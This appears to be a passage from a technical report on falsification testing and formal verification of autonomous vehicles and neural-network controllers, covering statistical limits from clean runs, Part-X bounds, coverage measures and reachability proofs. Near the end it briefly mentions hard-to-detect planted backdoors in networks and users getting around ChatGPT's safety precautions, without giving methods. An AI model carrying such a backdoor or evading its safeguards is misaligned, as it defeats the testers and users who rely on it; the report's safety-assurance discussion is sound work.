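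Sideways errors were similar across failures, while errors along the road varied more. The researchers infer that errors along the road influence the outcome more. The opposite could also be true, because an error that hardly affects the outcome can vary without preventing a failure, and the researchers also found that the collision required a leftward error. Replaying the failures with only one kind of error at a time would help settle this. The three clusters may also reflect the failures that one trained search tends to find rather than all the ways the planner can fail, since the researchers did not apply PCA to the more varied DiFS failures.

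The study did not measure the noise of real sensors. It treats the assumed distribution as the largest error that a specification would allow, and argues that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe. This argument holds only if real errors have the same form as the assumed ones, and they may not. The model scores each time step separately, so it rates a constant error of two standard deviations over 50 steps as $e^{-100}$ times as likely as no error, although a misaligned sensor could produce such an error on every trip.

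*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* only outlines the planner, which makes the tests hard for outsiders to repeat. It also states that it did not explore the gap between simulation and reality. The simulated collisions give the developers useful cases to investigate, but they are not yet evidence that a real truck would crash.

### Falsification at car makers

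Car makers have also used falsification on engines and other powertrain parts, where the first difficulty was often the lack of a testable requirement. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, report meeting requirements such as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence" in the industry. Their method, which they developed with engineers at Toyota, starts from a formula with blanks, such as

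$$\mathbf{G}_{[\tau,\infty)}\,(|x| < \pi).$$

In their study of a diesel engine's air supply, $x$ was the difference between the intake pressure and its target, $\tau$ the time the pressure takes to settle, and $\pi$ the permitted error. The method fills in the tightest values that all the runs so far satisfy, then uses a falsifier to look for a run that violates the resulting requirement. It adds that run to the collection and repeats until the falsifier finds no violations.

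After four rounds, the settling time had grown almost to the length of the simulation, and the error was still too large. The pressure was oscillating instead of settling. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and the researchers traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table. Nobody had needed to write a requirement against oscillation in advance to find it. Because the mistake was in the controller's data, it did not depend on how accurately the simulator modelled the engine. A violation that depends on fine details of the engine's physics would need checking on a real engine.

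Engineers at Volvo Cars had written their requirements as Simulink diagrams. *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, 2022) describes a program that automatically translated 94 of these requirements into STL, 58 for a model of an electric car's motor and 36 for a model of its battery. Each model contained more than 18,000 Simulink blocks, compared with 69 in the automatic-transmission benchmark. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) reports that falsification then ran continuously on both models to catch defects during development. The translated formulas agreed with the original diagrams in all these runs, although nobody had proved the translation correct.

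Volvo's real requirements are confidential, so in his earlier thesis Lidén Eddeland uses an invented example to show what formalising a requirement involves. He breaks "The car should be comfortable to drive" into narrower requirements. One is that the cabin must reach 21 degrees within 2 minutes and never exceed 23, which is easy to write in STL. Another is that the seats must be ergonomic, which a software simulation cannot test. A car could meet every formula and still be uncomfortable, so somebody also has to drive it to judge its comfort.

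Several obstacles made falsification harder to adopt. Teaching engineers temporal logic is expensive, which is why the automatic translation mattered. Lidén Eddeland also found that models could contain compiled code from suppliers, that many signals had only a few discrete values and so gave the search little guidance, and that choosing an input parameterisation was often difficult in practice. One simulation could take about a minute, and at that speed a separate budget of 1,500 simulations for each of the 94 requirements would take 98 days on one computer. He therefore developed a method that considers all of a model's requirements together and concentrates on the inputs that affect the requirement it is currently targeting.

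Confidentiality also makes it hard for outside researchers to work on these problems. In *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues noted the lack of suitable open models and published a set of engine-control problems from Toyota. Lidén Eddeland and his co-workers published requirements that kept the structure of Volvo's but were disguised and rewritten for the automatic-transmission car. The largest requirement contains 1,562 logical operators.

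Before track testing, engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by connecting some of the car's real hardware to a simulation of the rest. This can reveal hardware problems that a pure simulation can't, but the tests have to run in real time, and the inputs must not damage the equipment or start a fire. Lidén Eddeland names falsification under these limits as a subject for future research.

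## What a search that finds no violation establishes

When a falsification campaign uses its whole budget without finding a counterexample, the value of the passing runs depends on how the tool chose them. Independent random runs put an upper limit on the failure rate, but runs from a search that learns from earlier results do not, so their value depends on how good the search is at finding violations. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) calls the meaning of an unsuccessful search an important open question and argues that it must be answered before falsification can become part of assurance procedures.

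### Random runs without a failure

Suppose each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with $n$ clean runs:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 1,500 runs pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one campaign in 20 would pass all 1,500 runs. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million runs without a failure. This calculation works for any system, however large its neural network, but only if three conditions hold.

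The runs must be independent. If a tester makes 1,500 slightly different copies of one scene, the copies will tend to pass or fail together, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

The runs must also come from the operational distribution, or the limit on the violation rate will apply to a different mix of situations. In the 2026 contest, random sampling found no violation of the speed limit AT1 in 15,000 attempts in the fixed input format, so fewer than 0.02 per cent of such inputs break it. But these inputs move the pedals to random positions every 5 seconds, which no driver does. A driver joining a motorway might hold the throttle fully open, which breaks the requirement.

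Finally, the system must stay the same throughout. If an engineer finds a failure in run 900, repairs it and completes 600 more runs without a failure, only those 600 count, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The limit is then 0.5 per cent.

A low upper limit on the failure rate is compatible with known failures. In the study of a commercial truck planner, 2,000 plain random runs produced no collision, which limits the collision rate to 0.15 per cent under the assumed sensor noise. Guided searches did find collisions in the same planner.

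Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same calculation to road tests in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

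without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only limiting it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Developers also update their software many times in 12 years, and the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale, and that developers need other methods, including simulation.

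### Why the limit does not apply to an adaptive search

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next input, so its runs are neither independent nor representative. Suppose a tool simulates 100 random inputs, then 1,400 more from the 1 per cent of the input space where the margins were smallest. The system fails in a different 2 per cent of the space, and robustness does not drop near that region. The 100 random inputs all miss it with probability $0.98^{100}$, or 13 per cent, and the other 1,400 never enter it. In that case, an engineer who put all 1,500 runs into the formula would get an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the failing share, a tenth of its true value.

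The engineer could instead apply the formula to the 100 random draws alone, which gives a limit of 3 per cent. A tester who wants both a limit and a guided search can therefore reserve some simulation runs for independent draws. Importance sampling can also correct for a changed distribution, but only if the tester knows the probability of each draw.

Some search methods have been proven to converge asymptotically, which means that the chance of finding a violation approaches 100 per cent as the number of simulations, $n$, grows without limit. Uniform random sampling converges because the chance of missing every violation is $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero if the share of inputs that cause a violation, $p$, is above zero. Simulated annealing has a similar guarantee if the temperature falls slowly enough.

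Proofs of global convergence show that a search would eventually try every part of the input space if it ran forever. An engineer can't tell from them how much a finite number of simulations has achieved, because that depends on $p$, the unknown fraction of inputs that violate the requirement. If $p$ is one in a million, 1,500 random draws have a 99.85 per cent chance of finding no violation. Pedrielli and colleagues note that globally convergent methods often need many simulations to get a good result.

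A guided search aims at failures, so finding no violation in 1,500 guided runs can be stronger evidence than finding none in 1,500 random runs, if the search is good at finding the kind of failure the system might have.

### The power of a search

The power of a search is the probability that it finds a violation when one exists. If the engineer's probability that a violation exists is $\pi$ before the search, and the search has power $w$, then after an unsuccessful search it is

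$$\frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability that a system has a violation is 50 per cent. If a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation when one exists, finding none lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If the search has only a 30 per cent chance, the probability falls only to about 41 per cent. For a new vision system with a prior of 90 per cent, even the stronger search leaves a probability of about 47 per cent.

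Repeating a search with a new random seed helps when earlier runs were unlucky, but not when the method is unsuited to the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report ten runs of LLM-Falsifier on each of 21 requirements. At least one entrant in the 2025 contest had reported a violation of each requirement, so a perfect search would have succeeded every time. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in 156 of the 210 runs, or 74 per cent. If each run had an independent 74 per cent chance of success, all ten runs on a requirement would fail about once in 800,000 attempts. In fact, all ten failed on four requirements, all ten succeeded on 15, and results were mixed on the other two. The relevant power of a ten-run campaign is therefore 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent.

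An average over benchmarks is a poor guide to the search's power on a new system, so the engineer has to measure it on the system itself. One way is to seed faults, which software testers call mutation testing. The engineer makes copies of the system, puts a known fault in each, and runs the same search with the same budget on all of them. A fault might be a brake command that arrives 0.3 seconds late or a wrong value in a lookup table. For a neural network, the engineer can override the output in a small region, for example so that it reports a clear road whenever the obstacle is 40 to 45 metres away and the light is dim. By shrinking that region in steps, the engineer can find out how rare a failure can become before the search starts to miss it.

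If a search finds 27 of 30 seeded faults, its estimated power is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 73 to 98 per cent. If the prior probability of a violation is 50 per cent and the search finds none, the probability that one remains could be from 2 to 21 per cent.

The choice of faults can cause a larger error than the small sample. A seeded fault belongs in the count only if it makes the system violate the requirement, and the engineer usually confirms this by finding a counterexample. Faults whose counterexamples are hard to find are therefore left out, which makes the search look stronger than it is. Overriding a network output can make the search look weaker than it is, because the resulting failure may have no near misses around it, whereas a natural weakness often gets gradually worse in a way that can guide the search. Seeded faults also provide no evidence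 about mistakes that nobody thought of, such as a missing type of road user.

### Part-X

Part-X, an optimiser for Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates how much of the input space violates the requirement. It treats the permitted inputs as a box with one dimension for each number that the search can choose. It then works as follows:

1. Simulate some inputs spread across the box, and then others with a high expected improvement, as in Bayesian optimisation.
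2. Fit a Gaussian process to the runs in this box, with prediction $\hat h$ and standard deviation $\hat s$.
3. Find the lowest value of $\hat h - 1.96\,\hat s$ and the highest value of $\hat h + 1.96\,\hat s$ in the box.
4. If the lowest value is above zero, label the box as satisfying the requirement. If the highest value is below zero, label it as violating. Otherwise, cut the box in two along a random dimension and repeat the process for each half.
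5. Keep running some simulations in the labelled boxes, mostly where the model gives violations the highest probability, and remove a label if the new results no longer support it.

For example, suppose the lowest predicted robustness in a box is 3. With a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, the cautious estimate is $3 - 1.96 = 1.04$, and Part-X labels the box as satisfying. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is −0.92, and Part-X cuts the box. Part-X stops when it has labelled every box, when the remaining boxes are too small to cut, or when the budget runs out. The violating boxes' share of the total volume is the estimated *violating volume*.

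Part-X fits a separate Gaussian process to each box, which helps when a system's robustness jumps, because different processes can fit the two sides of the jump. It can also label boxes using runs from another tool, without new simulations. Boxes with too few runs stay unlabelled, so an engineer could use the labels to see which parts of the space a search that found no violation had barely tested.

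Pedrielli and colleagues derive probabilistic bounds on the volume that Part-X mislabels, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of the fitted models. If robustness drops sharply in a narrow region between the simulated inputs, the Gaussian process can predict robustness well above zero there with a small standard deviation.

The large number of input dimensions is another difficulty. In the contest's fixed format, an input for the line of five cars consists of 40 numbers, 20 each for the throttle and the brake. Part-X had a budget of 2,000 simulations and used at least 20 new ones each time it examined an unlabelled box, so it could examine at most 100 boxes, while halving every dimension once would produce about a trillion.

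### Reading the contest's bounds

Khandait and colleagues' 2026 results include Part-X's 95 per cent bounds on the violating volume, which they carried over unchanged from 2025. They decline to analyse the bounds in depth, so the interpretation that follows is this report's own reading of their tables.

The results for AT51, the requirement to stay in first gear after shifting into it, depend heavily on the permitted inputs. In the free format, the Part-X team used smooth curves through the control points. Part-X found no violation in ten runs, and its lower and upper bounds on the violating volume were both zero. In the fixed format, where the pedals can jump, it found a violation of the same requirement by the same car in all ten runs, after 13.3 simulations on average, and put the violating volume between 22 and 59 per cent. The zero bounds therefore apply at most to smooth pedal movements,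 although the free format also allows jumps.

For CCx, which requires every pair of neighbouring cars to stay more than 7.5 apart, the bounds contradict Part-X's own results. Part-X found violations in nine of ten runs with smooth inputs and in all ten with piecewise-constant inputs, yet all four reported bounds are zero. This may be because the counterexamples lay in boxes that Part-X labelled as satisfying or never labelled. LLM-Falsifier found violations in all ten runs with the same kind of smooth inputs.

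The random sampling results provide a further check because every entrant in the fixed format searches the same input space. The share of random inputs that violate a requirement therefore estimates the volume that Part-X is designed to bound. The shares below are calculated from the reported success rates and mean numbers of simulations, counting each failed run as 1,500 simulations.

| Requirement (fixed format) | Violations found by random sampling | Violating share | Part-X bounds |
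|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AT2 | 10 in 188 | 5.3% | 11.6 to 27.7% |
| AT51 | 10 in 205 | 4.9% | 22.2 to 58.6% |
| AT52 | 10 in 741 | 1.3% | 0 to 0% |
| AT6b | 10 in 4,722 | 0.2% | 3.4 to 19.7% |
| CC4 | 0 in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0% |
| CCx | 6 in about 8,400 | 0.07% | 0 to 0% |

An estimate from ten violations is accurate to within a factor of about two. Even with that margin, Part-X's bounds are too high for AT2, AT51 and AT6b, and too low for AT52 and CCx. Unless the two entries sampled different inputs despite the prescribed format, these bounds are less reliable than their 95 per cent label implies. AT52 is the most worrying case, because its upper bound of zero suggests safety, yet about one random input in 75 breaks the requirement.

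Part-X found no violation of CC4 in either format, and neither did random sampling. ForeSee found violations in eight of its ten runs in the fixed format, and the contest's checker confirmed all eight. The violating volume may well be close to zero, but a good search can still find a counterexample in a volume that small.

The steam condenser shows that whether a search finds a violation can depend on which tools take part. Khandait and colleagues reported in 2025 that FReaK found violations of the condenser's pressure requirement in all ten of its runs in the free format, after 45.1 simulations on average, and the independent checker confirmed all ten counterexamples. FReaK did not take part in 2026. No tool with a 2026 result found a violation, and Part-X's bounds in the free format are both zero, so a reader of the 2026 tables alone might reasonably believe that the neural controller is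 safe.

This does not necessarily contradict Part-X's bounds for the condenser, because each team chooses its own inputs in the free format. The 2025 report states that FReaK's inputs were either smooth or piecewise constant, but not which it used for the condenser. In the fixed format, FReaK has no result for the condenser and nobody has reported a violation, so the question is still open there.

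### Coverage measures

A tester can measure how thoroughly the runs explored the space instead of estimating a probability. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) lists several existing measures. Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tested points are spread, dispersion measures the largest unexplored gap, and a grid-cell count is the number of cells that contain a tested point.

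Researchers have mostly applied these measures to the states that a system reaches. In a large industrial model, the tester may be unable to observe the full state, and some states may be unreachable. A search that tries to cover them would waste its budget. Adimoolam and colleagues therefore measure coverage of the inputs, which the tester controls. They divide the input space into $l$ cells, count the $N_c$ cells that contain at least one tested input, and define cell occupancy as

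$$H = \frac{\log N_c}{\log l}.$$

Occupancy is a ratio of logarithms because the number of cells is usually enormous compared with the number of tests. The resulting figures are a convenient size but easy to misread. For example, dividing the range of each of the transmission car's ten control points into ten parts makes 10 billion cells. If 1,500 runs all land in different cells, the occupancy is $\log 1{,}500 / \log 10^{10} = 0.32$. The runs have entered only 0.000015 per cent of the cells, so reading 0.32 as 32 per cent coverage would be badly wrong.

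Adimoolam and colleagues also prove that a search that keeps entering new cells will find a violation after a finite number of runs, provided the cells are small enough. The proof assumes that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and that some counterexample remains one after any sufficiently small change. The engineer doesn't know how small the cells must be, and with 10 billion cells the search could need 10 billion runs. If the engineer also knows a limit on how fast robustness changes between neighbouring inputs, a sufficiently fine grid of passing runs can prove that there is no violation.

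Coverage helps guide a search. Adimoolam and colleagues combined it with a classifier that identifies regions of low robustness and with local searches using CMA-ES. Their method found a violation of a difficult requirement on an engine-control benchmark with every random seed they tried, which neither pseudo-random sampling nor CMA-ES alone achieved. A coverage figure can also show that a campaign neglected part of the space, for example by hardly ever using the brake. It doesn't measure the failure rate, and it covers only the dimensions the tester included, so even full coverage reveals nothing about fog if no input represents it.

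### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

A count of passes ignores how large the margins were. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi developed for designing controllers under uncertainty, can make use of them. The engineer draws $N$ independent situations and chooses $d$ numbers that satisfy a constraint in every one, by solving a convex optimisation problem. Let $V$ be the probability that a new situation breaks the constraint. Under mild technical conditions,

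$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

In the simplest use, $d = 1$ and the single number is the lowest robustness in the sample. The right-hand side becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same expression as in the zero-failure limit. If the smallest margin in 1,500 runs of a braking car was 0.8 metres, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.2 per cent of further runs would have a smaller margin. Fitting more numbers weakens the guarantee. With the same number of runs and the same confidence, an envelope around the car's trajectories that takes ten numbers to describe could fail to contain up to about 1 per cent of new trajectories. Only the fitting problem has to be convex, so the car itself can contain any neural network.

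Conformal prediction makes a related statement about the next run. It assumes that the earlier runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If $\rho_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest robustness in $n$ runs, then

$$\Pr\left(\rho_{\text{new}} < \rho_{(k)}\right) \le \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

After 1,500 runs, the chance that the next run has a new lowest margin is thus at most 1 in 1,501, or 0.07 per cent. This conformal figure is lower than the scenario approach's 0.2 per cent because it is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, including unlucky ones, whereas the scenario figure holds for at least 95 per cent of such samples individually.

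Conformal prediction can also put an error margin on a surrogate model. Suppose a surrogate overestimated robustness by more than 0.5 in 99 of 999 random test runs. If it predicts a robustness of 2 for a new random input, the true value will be at least 1.5 with a probability of about 90 per cent, averaged over all inputs. The guarantee does not cover an input that a falsifier selected, because the search may favour inputs where the surrogate is wrong.

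Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier method that decides whether to keep, remove or subdivide a region of the input space. It uses conformal regression, a version of conformal prediction for numerical estimates. The method's guarantee covers random inputs within a region, drawn from a distribution that the user must specify in advance.

### When the distribution changes

The zero-failure limit, the scenario approach and conformal prediction all assume that future situations come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose an engineer completes 1,500 clean runs in dry weather, and 5 per cent of real journeys take place in rain. The runs give no information about the rain, so the car might fail on every wet journey. The limit on the overall failure rate is then

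$$0.95 \times 0.2\% + 5\% \approx 5.2\%,$$

which is 26 times the limit for dry weather. Another million dry runs would still leave it at 5 per cent, while 1,500 clean runs in the rain would bring it down to about 0.2 per cent.

Differences between how often situations occur in the tests and on the road matter less if the tests include every situation. If no situation is more than ten times as common on the road as in the tests, the failure rate on the road is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so an upper limit of 0.2 per cent in the tests becomes 2 per cent on the road. Weighting each run by the ratio of its situation's frequency on the road to its frequency in the tests often gives a tighter limit, but these ratios are hardest to estimate for rare situations, where many of the failures may occur.

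The system can also change its own operational distribution. If a new car brakes earlier than its predecessor, drivers behind it may follow at different distances, so that a traffic model based on the old car no longer matches real traffic. Engineers can detect such changes after release by comparing recorded journeys with the test distribution.

### What to report

A statement that "the tool found no violation in 1,500 simulations" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A useful report of an unsuccessful campaign would include:

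- The exact versions of the system and the simulator, and the requirement as a formula. For a requirement with a trigger, the number of runs in which the trigger occurred.
- The range of every input, the number and spacing of control points, and the interpolation between them. AT51 shows that these choices can reverse the result.
- The search method, its settings, the budget and the number of repetitions, including searches that the team abandoned. The truck study showed how much a single learning rate can matter.
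- The number of independent random runs, the distribution they came from, and a failure-rate limit calculated from those runs alone.
- The seeded faults that the same search found and missed, with a description of each.
- The lowest robustness and the input that produced it, so that other people can continue the search from there.
- Any counterexample from another tool, an earlier version or a road test, and what the team did about it.
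- Known conditions of use that the tests left out.

For an emergency braking system, the summary might read:

> Version 4.2 kept more than 5 metres from the obstacle in all 1,500 independent runs drawn from our model of dry-weather traffic. Under that model, its failure rate is below 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A separate CMA-ES search of 1,500 runs found no violation, and the smallest margin was 0.4 metres. The same search found 27 of 30 seeded faults and missed three that delayed braking only in dim light. We did not test rain, fog or more than one obstacle.

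## How falsification compares with formal proof

Even a well-reported search that finds no violation does not show that none exists. A formal proof can settle the question for a mathematical model, because it covers every permitted input, including those that nobody simulated.

A requirement makes a universal claim about the model:

$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and all } u \in U, \quad M(x_0, u) \models \varphi.$$

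A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system meets its requirement for every permitted input. Even a million passing runs don't prove the claim, because there are normally infinitely many permitted inputs and an untested one could fail. They can contribute to a proof only with an extra assumption that connects tested inputs to untested ones, such as a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories can move apart.

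A refutation can be wrong when the simulated result is very close to a limit, because numerical error can reverse it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proof tool CORA guards against this. When a simulated run violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before it reports a violation.

### What a reachability proof covers

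Most automatic proofs about these systems use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the model can reach from given initial states within a given time. If no state in the set violates the requirement, no trajectory does.

Sasaki and colleagues report on a separate category of the ARCH-COMP contest, in which four tools try to prove or refute requirements on systems with neural-network controllers. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another. The cars start between 79 and 100 apart, and the car in front suddenly brakes. For 5 seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. A reachability tool proceeds as follows:

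1. Take the set of all permitted initial states.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can give for those states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the cars can reach in the next 0.1 seconds with those outputs.
4. Repeat from the new set until 5 seconds have passed.

CORA proved this requirement in 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and JuliaReach in 0.5. Each proof covers infinitely many combinations of starting positions and speeds, but not what happens after the first five seconds of driving, or if the car in front brakes harder than the benchmark specifies.

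The proof tools need the equations of the physical system, every weight of the network, and a limit on every disturbance. Engineers often can't supply the equations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) write in *DRYVR* that extracting them from real control models is usually infeasible.

### Why a safe system can stay unproved

A computer can rarely represent the exact reachable set, so the tools compute a larger set with a simpler shape, called an over-approximation. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains an unsafe state, the system might reach that state, or the approximation might have added it.

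The overestimate can grow quickly in a feedback loop. Suppose a controller observes a state $x$ and outputs $u = -x$, and the next state is $x + 0.5u$. The state halves at every step, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. A crude analysis that stores only the range of each quantity ignores the dependence of $u$ on $x$. It allows $x = 1$ with $u = 1$, although the controller outputs $u = -1$ in that state, and so computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps the computed range is about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. Better tools track how the quantities depend on one another, but they still lose some of this information at every step.

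A standard remedy is to split the initial states into smaller sets and analyse each one separately, which takes more time. One benchmark requires a neural controller to bring a four-rotor drone to a target height. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not prove it, although simulations indicated that the controller was correct. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank each of the six initial ranges to a hundredth of its width, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

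Readers have to check which initial states a proof covers. CORA's results list a cart-pole balancing benchmark as verified, but the proof applies to initial ranges only 40 per cent as wide as the benchmark's. Because there are four ranges, the proof covers less than 3 per cent of the volume of the benchmark's initial states.

### From one run to a whole neighbourhood

Simulation-driven verification builds a proof out of ordinary runs. It relies on a discrepancy function, which limits how far apart two trajectories can be at time $t$, given how far apart they started. A common form is

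$$|\tau_1(t) - \tau_2(t)| \le K e^{\gamma t}\, |\tau_1(0) - \tau_2(0)|,$$

where $K$ and $\gamma$ are constants. This supplies the distance $\delta$ that Fainekos and Pappas needed to extend one run's verdict to its neighbours.

Suppose $K = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and a run lasts 5 seconds. The distance between two trajectories can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. The tester divides the initial states into cells of width 0.1 and simulates a run from the centre of each. Every initial state in a cell differs from the centre by at most 0.05 in any coordinate, so its trajectory stays within 0.14 of the simulated one. If the simulated run stays more than 0.14 from every unsafe state, the whole cell is safe. If it comes closer without failing, the tester splits the cell and simulates again.

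The method needs many more runs as the number of dimensions grows. Covering a range of length 1 takes 10 cells of width 0.1, and a unit square takes 100. A unit cube in ten dimensions takes 10 billion, which would need 317 years at one second per run. Larger cells suffice where the margin is wide, but a sensitive system needs much smaller ones. With $\gamma = 2$, the distance between trajectories can grow by a factor of 22,000 in the same 5 seconds.

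The tool C2E2 applies this method to systems with known equations. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) explains that C2E2 uses local discrepancy functions, each valid only in a small part of the state space. These local bounds can be much tighter than a single bound for the whole space, which would have to allow for the most sensitive region, and the proof remains valid.

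DryVR, the tool that Fan and colleagues introduced, works without the equations. The user supplies a black-box simulator for each mode of the system, such as cruising or changing lane, and a graph that shows which mode can follow which and when. DryVR learns the discrepancy function from runs. Taking logarithms of the inequality above gives

$$\ln \frac{|\tau_1(t) - \tau_2(t)|}{|\tau_1(0) - \tau_2(0)|} \le \gamma t + \ln K,$$

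so DryVR plots the left-hand side against time for pairs of runs and finds a low straight line that passes above all the points. The line's slope is $\gamma$ and its intercept is $\ln K$.

In one scenario, a car overtakes another that starts a short distance ahead. DryVR took 208 seconds to report the manoeuvre safe when the other car started at a position between 14 and 16, and 153 seconds to find a counterexample when it started between 4 and 6.5.

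DryVR's "safe" verdict is weaker than C2E2's because it holds only if the learned line is also above the points that DryVR never sampled. Fan and colleagues prove that with $k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ random samples, there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that the line is too low for less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points. For $\varepsilon = 1$ per cent and $\delta = 5$ per cent, this gives 300 samples. That number is somewhat optimistic because the proof assumes the line is fixed before sampling, whereas DryVR fits it to the samples. The scenario approach accounts for fitting two numbers and requires about 470 samples.

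In tests with 1,000 new runs per mode, lines learned from more than 20 runs were correct for over 99.9 per cent of the points. That is very accurate for an estimate, but a proof must hold for every point. If trajectories separate quickly only near one rare starting speed, at which the car changes gear, the random runs may all miss that speed. DryVR would then underestimate how far trajectories spread and could report an unsafe system as safe.

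### A double pendulum, refuted and proved

Sasaki and colleagues report one benchmark on which the tools both refuted and proved requirements. A neural network balances two connected rods by applying a torque to each. The rods' angles and rotation speeds all start between 1 and 1.3. The benchmark includes two networks, labelled "more robust" and "less robust", each with a different requirement.

| Tool | "More robust" network: all four values between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s | "Less robust" network: all four values between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s |
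|---|---|---|
| CORA | Refuted in 5.6 s | Unknown after 5.6 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Refuted in 1.2 s | Proved in 67 s |
| JuliaReach | Refuted in 0.4 s | Proved in 825 s |

JuliaReach took about 2,000 times as long to prove one requirement as to refute the other. The comparison favours refutation, because JuliaReach started its failing run with all four quantities at their highest permitted values, and the time excludes any effort its developers spent choosing that point. The networks' labels are also misleading, because the "more robust" network had to stay within narrower limits.

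A failed proof does not show whether a system is safe. For the "less robust" network, CORA simulated random runs and found no violation, then tried to prove the requirement and failed, so its result was "unknown". The other two tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved the network safe after splitting the initial states into 225 and 72 parts, respectively.

### The case for proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in safety-critical AI systems. One of their main concerns is that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They propose that developers combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee.

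If a network fails on one input in a trillion, three million random simulations have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of including a failing input. A guided search does no better if nearby inputs show no sign of the failure. But an attacker who planted the fault can trigger it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that such a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A proof that covers all inputs does not depend on how rare the failing ones are.

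They also point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and put black-box fuzzing at level 4. Like most falsifiers, black-box fuzzing chooses new tests based on the system's earlier responses. A method that would cover every input if it ran forever is at level 6. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, which requires a formula for how much of the space a finite search has left uncovered.

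### The case for testing

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes that such guarantees are achievable for physical systems. He uses self-driving cars as a test case. Lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily in them, yet no manufacturer supplies a proof that its cars will not crash. He also describes the Perseverance lander, whose engineers formally verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

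Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests programs with randomised inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the program that runs.

The contest results support the point about size. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, so none of them could process a camera image. A proof about a braking controller that receives the exact distance to an obstacle would not reveal the weakness in AlexNet that Dreossi and colleagues found in their braking study.

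Some researchers support both approaches. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both the braking study and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which recommends Scenic for modelling traffic. Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several.

### Whether the simulator gap affects both

A formal proof holds only for the model it uses, just as a passed simulation test holds only for the simulator. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

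On the single pendulum, another contest benchmark, tools reached different results under different assumptions about when the network acts. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled the network as updating its torque every 0.05 seconds, and all three proved the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the network as acting continuously and found a violation. Both results can be correct, since they concern different models.

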